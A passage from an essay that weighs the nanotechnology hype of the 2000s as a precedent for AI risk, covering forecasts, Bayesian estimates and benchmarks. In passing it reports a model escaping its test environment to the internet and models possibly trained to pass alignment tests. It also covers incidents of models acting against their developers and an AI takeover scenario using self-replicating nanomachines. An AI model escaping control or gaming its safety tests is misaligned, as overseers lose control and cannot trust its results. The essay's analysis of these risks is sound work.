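With no disasters in three cases, that gives a one in five chance of disaster in the next. It would take 98 harmless cases to bring the figure down to 1 percent. The calculation shows only that a short list of harmless cases gives little reassurance. It doesn't estimate the danger from AI, because people know much more about AI than a count of past scares.

A longer list would have problems too. If a fear of extinction had come true, nobody would be alive to write about it, so no such fear on record has come true, however dangerous new technologies are. The record is mixed for smaller disasters. For example, public-health scientists who warned about leaded petrol in the 1920s were right, and people don't call their warning a panic today.

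Boran concedes that the loudest warnings about AI come from the people building it, which she considers new. It is only partly new, since Drexler warned about his own proposal, though he had not built anything. She also suggests that people are less likely to check the maths behind a scarier phrase. The maths behind grey goo was fine, but nobody could build the first machine.

### Whom to believe about AI

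Ball returned to the subject after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10 percent. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) complains that interviewers never asked where such a number came from. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, in the November 2026 issue of *Prospect*, he adds that society has let the AI industry set the terms of the debate. The earlier warnings he cites there include those in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and from the physicist Stephen Hawking, but none about nanotechnology.

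Ball argues that knowing how to build a system doesn't make someone an expert on what it will do to the world. He doesn't accuse Coxon of bad faith, and he applies the same argument to optimists such as Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who has forecast that AI could end all disease in about a decade. The argument doesn't depend on nanotechnology, and that precedent would not help much in judging Coxon, who was a baby when Yudkowsky made his forecast. If readers discount optimistic and pessimistic insiders alike, they will have to look at the evidence about AI itself.

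Ball does this briefly when he discusses an OpenAI model that got out of a test environment and into the data platform Hugging Face. He cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who pointed out that the usual safeguards were switched off and that engineers had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. By her account, OpenAI was responsible, and Ball agrees. But carelessness by companies is one way AI could become dangerous, so her account isn't very reassuring.

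### The same people, twenty years later

In 2005 Jones spoke at a weekend meeting of the Foresight Institute in San Francisco, where he met Drexler and other prominent transhumanists. Most people there expected molecular nanotechnology to soon bring material abundance and an end to ageing, and expected humans to merge with intelligent machines or be surpassed by them. The audience included dot-com millionaires, senior figures from the military-industrial complex and a few congressmen.

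He recalls the meeting in *The enduring appeal of superintelligence, superabundance, and eternal life*, his review of *More Everything Forever* (2025) by the astrophysicist Adam Becker. Becker argues that some of the richest men in technology hold an "ideology of technological salvation", in which every human problem is technological and technology will eventually overcome death. Jones agrees, and thinks people with hundreds of billions of dollars now support the beliefs he encountered in 2005. In another review, *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, Farrell (2025) notes that Becker begins with Yudkowsky, whose hopes for humanity include perfect health and immortality.

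Jones disagrees with Becker about the technology. He finds Becker "rather dismissive" of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and expects AI to have a large economic effect, for example on internet search and computer programming. He doubts the jump from there to artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, when people imagine it as an oracle that could solve problems like climate change on request. He also agrees with Becker that the term has no fixed meaning. Jones thinks that a decade ago, anyone discussing AGI would have assumed it had agency and some kind of consciousness. Becker quotes a newer definition, a machine that can do any economically productive activity a human does, which Jones considers vague and much weaker.

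Jones is right that a company could meet the weaker definition without producing an oracle. But a machine that could do all economically productive work would change the world enormously, and could be dangerous, whether or not it was conscious. His examples of what AI is good for date from around the end of 2025 and already look too modest.

A more general weakness of the shared-belief argument is that two ideas from the same people can fare very differently. According to Soft Machines, Ray Kurzweil predicted in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that full molecular nanotechnology would arrive around 2025 and superhuman AI in 2029. Both forecasts came from the same movement and reflected the same hopes. Molecular nanotechnology remains largely unrealised, while Jones himself writes that nobody can doubt the progress in AI. Kurzweil may still be wrong about 2029, but his failed nanotechnology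 forecast was a poor guide to how far AI would get.

### When an AI catastrophe needs nanotechnology

The two forecasts are also linked because Kurzweil relied on nanotechnology to give superintelligent machines control over the physical world, and some accounts of how AI might kill everyone rely on it too. One of these accounts involves "diamondoid bacteria", hypothetical microbe-sized machines made of diamond-like material. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that the critic Émile Torres called the term "patently ridiculous" and cited it as a reason to dismiss AI risk.

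Whether such a scenario is possible depends partly on what has held nanotechnology back. In his 1999 essay, Yudkowsky wrote that 100 kilobytes of information from the future could specify a protein that would lead to nanotechnology "overnight". If he was right that what's missing is knowledge, a sufficiently intelligent AI might supply it. Jones suspects that Drexler's design conflicts with nanoscale physics, in which case it's not clear that AI would help. The recent experiments are consistent with both views. They followed decades of theory, and AI might greatly shorten that kind of work, but someone would still have to test the ideas by pressing molecules against silicon.

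This is the only version of the comparison in which the physics of assemblers bears directly on the danger from AI. But showing that assemblers can't work would rule out only the scenarios that need them. An AI that helped someone engineer a pandemic would not need assemblers, because viruses already copy themselves. The Oxford participants gave an engineered pandemic a 30 percent chance of killing at least a million people by 2100, higher than their figure for nanotech weapons.

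### What a loss of faith would cost

*Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s* uses the precedent without predicting that AI will fail. It argues that the public image of nanotechnology, tiny machines placing atoms, was separate from the chemistry that produced useful things. When people stopped believing in nanobots, companies could drop the word "nano" and keep selling televisions and medicines. AI companies would find that harder, because the idea of a thinking machine is part of both the field's name and their products. Far more money is also at stake, most of it private, and the essay predicts a "violent repricing" if the public stops believing in AGI.

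A crash of that kind could delay AI by making computing power and research harder to fund, so this version of the argument is relevant to timelines. But investors can lose faith in a technology for reasons unrelated to its eventual limits, or stay confident for some time after it has reached them. The argument would matter less if AI products earned enough to pay for further development.

### Maynard and Dudley's opposite lesson

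Andrew Maynard and Sean Dudley, writing in The Conversation in 2023, describe the same years as a success. Nanotechnology's supporters had watched the public turn against genetically modified crops and feared a similar backlash. Campaign groups disputed claims that the technology was safe, and environmental extremists bombed researchers. In response, governments and scientists brought critics, ethicists and members of the public into the discussion. A 2003 US law made this a commitment of the federal programme, and international bodies worked on shared standards. Maynard and Dudley think these efforts laid the foundation for nanotechnology to thrive. They criticise American politicians for consulting mostly company executives and technical experts about AI.

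Maynard helped lead this work as co-chair of a federal group on nanotechnology's health and environmental effects, so he knows it well but also has a stake in its reputation. It's hard to tell how much the engagement achieved, since lipid nanoparticles and smaller transistors might have succeeded without it. Regulators also never had to contain an assembler, so the experience is better evidence about managing ordinary hazards, such as toxic particles, than about controlling a technology that could kill everyone.

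Still, their recommendation doesn't depend on anyone's forecast of AGI, and even a mistaken fear can prompt useful work. Boran recalls that grey goo became a media event after the future King Charles asked the Royal Society to look into nanotechnology. The inquiry set that fear aside but drew attention to loose nanoparticles. In December 2026 Charles brought AI developers to Britain for the second time in three months. Associated Press' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) reports that representatives of Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic attended the publication of ten principles, under which developers should address "potential existential risks".

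## The reply that AI already works, and how far it reaches

People who reject the comparison with nanotechnology usually argue that nobody ever built an assembler, whereas AI systems already do much of what forecasters expected of them. Kurzweil's forecast for nanotechnology has come due without an assembler, while his forecast for superhuman AI is not due until 2029. Even Jones concedes that AI has come a long way.

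The reply that AI already works is strong against the claim that AI will stall, but weaker against the claim that AI will take longer than forecast. It has little bearing on whether AI is dangerous.

### What AI has done so far

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 percent. Thirteen months later, Anthropic announced a new model in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) and reported that it scored 41.3 percent. The model still fell short on nearly three in five projects, but the best score had risen more than sixteenfold. By comparison, molecular nanotechnology took 37 years to get from 35 xenon atoms resting on nickel to 18 carbon atoms bonded to silicon.

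AI's progress in mathematics surprised forecasters even more. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would not solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set with a $1 million prize for each, until about 2054. AI seems to have solved one of them in September 2026, and had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had predicted something similar in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

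Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but also underestimated it, and only company leaders overestimated it, slightly. Todd had argued in March 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, so he has some interest in this result, but he also reports an error of his own. He expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94 percent by September.

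"Almost everyone" is probably too strong. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 percent. The actual score was 40.7 percent. The median was also fairly close on two other tests, and its one large error was on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where AI scored 20 points higher than forecast. Still, neither set of forecasts resembles those for nanotechnology, which greatly overestimated progress.

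AI also has customers, which a half-built assembler could never have had. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count the two companies had $100 billion by July. Revenue isn't profit, and investors may still lose patience, but AI developers can sell each improvement as they make it.

### How far a demonstration should move an estimate

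Bayes' rule can show how the reply changes a sceptic's estimate, here with invented numbers. Suppose the sceptic starts from a reference class, a set of past cases used to estimate how a new one will turn out. The cases are heavily promoted technologies, and one in ten delivered what its promoters promised. That gives AI a 10 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 9. The sceptic then sees a working demonstration of AI that is nine times likelier if AI will deliver what its promoters promise than if it will not. The demonstration raises the estimate to 50 percent, as the disinterested expert's endorsement of the assembler did.

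Suppose the sceptic also starts with a 10 percent chance that AI will cause a catastrophe. The same demonstration might be only 1.5 times likelier if it will than if it won't:

1/9 × 1.5 = 1/6, or about 14 percent

The starting point depends on which technologies the reference class includes. If three in ten had delivered, the demonstration would raise the first estimate from 30 percent to about 79 percent. The factor of nine depends on how often failed technologies also had impressive demonstrations. If they often did, the factor might be only two, and the estimate would rise from 10 percent to 18 percent. Further demonstrations count for less if anyone who saw the first would have expected them anyway.

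The factor of 1.5 is the most debatable. It fits the view that most of the danger comes from AI that falls well short of the promise, such as AI that helps a terrorist. Someone else may think that only AI that fulfils the promise could cause a catastrophe, and that it would have a one in five chance of doing so. When the demonstration raises their probability that AI will fulfil the promise from 10 to 50 percent, their estimate of catastrophe rises fivefold, from 2 to 10 percent, even though the demonstration gives them no evidence about whether one in five was right.

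Capability is relevant to danger, since a useless AI could do little harm. But we could learn that powerful AI is coming without learning what it will do.

### ChatGPT and IBM's atoms

A sceptic might accept the arithmetic but dispute the factor of nine. *Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s* suggests that ChatGPT may be the equivalent of IBM's xenon atoms, a real demonstration that made the wrong picture of the technology look right. IBM could have arranged its unreactive atoms whether or not assemblers were possible, so the factor for that demonstration, as evidence for assemblers, should have been not much above one.

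The essay argues from the field's history that AI is similar. People once considered chess the pinnacle of intelligence, but they did not conclude that chess programs were intelligent after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Chatbots then passed the Turing test, in which a machine tries to imitate a human in conversation. The essay holds that they did so by completing statistical patterns, without understanding, and that the industry then made reasoning and planning the real test.

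That history is a good reason to distrust any one benchmark, because a machine may meet it with a method that is useless for anything else. It is less persuasive about freelance work and open theorems, because a client can use a finished project and a proof is valid whether or not the prover understood it. The author also lists proven theorems among the benefits AI already provides, and observes that ChatGPT is both the famous demonstration and the product, unlike the xenon lettering, which nobody sold.

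The essay's comparison fits better where the work is hard to specify or check. In June 2026 METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI systems, tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had tried could solve. But on a more open-ended research task, it judged poorly which measures of success to focus on and which information mattered most. METR thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, though the tests were too easy to show the upper limit of its abilities. Anthropic has since released a stronger version.

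### How far away the broad milestones are

AI can make great progress in mathematics in a year and still be far from able to do everything. Mathematics may have been unusually easy to automate because a computer can often check the answers, which it can't do for a manager's decisions.

The date of a broad milestone also depends on its wording. If the milestone requires AI to outdo professionals in every occupation, it won't be met until AI does so in the last one, and AI might do most office work long before then.

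The wider economy gives cautious forecasters some support. Todd notes that AI has had no large effect on GDP or employment so far, as most forecasters expected. By his figures, AI assisted 5.7 percent of work tasks at the end of 2025, a small share but more than the 4 percent most forecasters had expected.

Whether AI is late therefore depends on whose forecast one uses. Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders promise in six months arrives in six to 18 months. Progress has thus been somewhat slower than they predicted, but much faster than the researchers surveyed in 2024 expected. Todd reports that events have moved 70 to 90 percent as quickly as in *AI 2027*, a scenario of especially fast progress towards AGI. The nanotechnology precedent would lead one to expect long delays across the board, but so far it has been a poor guide to AI.

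### Low risk from limited machines

The best outside evidence on danger is only partly reassuring. In October 2026, three METR researchers reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They agreed that the risk as of July was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

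The reviewers describe their review as fairly lightweight, and they based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but did neither.

If AI is safe mainly because it can't yet do enough, every advance that strengthens the reply to the nanotechnology comparison weakens the case for safety. The fear of grey goo faded partly because nanotechnology couldn't do enough either, and that reassurance has lasted for two decades because progress was so slow. AI is advancing much faster. In November, METR published a second review, on the risk that AI would automate AI research. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again found the catastrophic risk from the July models low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic's *Risk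 Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that dangerous abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

Better evidence about danger would have to come from something other than capability tests, and it is hard to get. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but training may have taught the models to do well on those tests. If so, a good score has a Bayes factor close to one, because a dangerous model would be about as likely to get it as a safe one.

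Cotra reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed part of their training after a wave of incidents in which models acted against their developers' intentions. Such incidents should raise the estimate of danger more than another theorem proved by AI would, especially when they occur despite working safeguards. The estimate should fall if a method that can reliably detect hidden goals finds none.

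### If AI builds the assembler

Kurzweil's singularity needs nanotechnology as well as AI, so Jones asks on Soft Machines whether the delay in nanotechnology must also delay the singularity. He says Silicon Valley's answer is no, because AGI will quickly develop molecular nanotechnology along with everything else. Jones thinks this might be plausible if politics alone had held the field back, but he suspects the design itself is at fault.

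Yudkowsky's diamondoid bacteria are a frightening version of the same expectation. In his scenario, an AI does the engineering that people couldn't and designs microscopic, free-living replicators like those of grey goo. They run on sunlight and copy themselves from elements in the air. They spread on the jet stream, hide in people's bloodstreams and kill everyone at once.

Attempts to build with diamond show how much engineering is needed. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle led the Nanofactory Collaboration, which began in the early 2000s and hoped to sell working nanofactories by 2030. Nearly all its work was theoretical. One study simulated designs for a tool that would place two carbon atoms on a diamond surface. Two such tools would fuse if their tips touched. In the simulation, even the better design pulled its carbon away again four times out of five. In a later simulation that used a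 more advanced method, the tool succeeded every time.

Experiments could have settled the matter, but the collaboration had only one experimental team, led by the physicist Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham. The team started on diamond in 2008 and gave up after ten months with a few blurry images. Diamond is so hard that researchers have to move a damaged microscope tip to a metal sample to repair it, then move it back. The team switched to silicon because they could often restore the tip there by pressing it into the surface, and they did much better. The Canadian team's carbon patterns of 2026, also on silicon, have since made some of the pessimism about placing atoms outdated, but that team hasn't produced a machine that can sustain itself on air and sunlight.

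AI could greatly shorten the theoretical work, but experiments are slow. A Go program can learn from 100,000 games a minute, while a chemist has to prepare a sample, run the experiment and work out what went wrong. People who take the scenario seriously answer that a million superintelligent systems, with humans doing the physical work in many laboratories at once, might need only a few years. They also point out that someone in 1600 would have thought flying machines impossible, which is true, but it took another three centuries to build one.

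The disagreement is partly about how many experiments it would take to invent assemblers, which nobody knows. If an AI must first control a large share of the world's laboratories and factories to invent them, it already has enormous power, so assemblers can't be the source of that power. The scenario is most plausible if a small, secret effort would be enough, but the history of the field suggests it wouldn't be.

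Doubts about that route do little to show that AI is safe, because AI could cause harm by other routes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces a reply to critics by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He writes that the company has had concerning results in trials of how much its models help people with biology, and has blocked possible attempts to use them for bioweapons. He was defending his company's record, so he had reason to stress its vigilance, but a firm that sells these models gains little from inventing such attempts.

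### The comfort of a precedent

The economic historian Adam Tooze distrusts historical comparisons for AI in general. In *Against historic normalization* (2026), he argues that people who are uncertain about the present turn to history and find a quietly reassuring story. They recall that fascism lost and that governments managed the nuclear arms race. They talk more about the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, than about Hiroshima. He thinks this leads them to underestimate how dangerous and how new the situation is.

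Tooze argues against the idea that the AI race repeats the Manhattan Project. He cites a colleague's remark that cancelling the bomb would not have caused a stock market crash, whereas stopping the AI boom might. AI differs from nanotechnology in the same way, because the public could lose interest in the federal nanotechnology programme without anyone's pension losing value.

Nanotechnology is a comforting precedent because it didn't end the world and it gave people vaccines and better televisions. That affects the 10 percent in the Bayesian example, which came from a list of past technologies that somebody had to choose, though it doesn't make the comparison wrong. If people choose precedents because their outcomes were bearable, the list will leave out technologies that worked as promised and killed many people. A list that began with the atomic bomb would give both estimates a different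 starting point.
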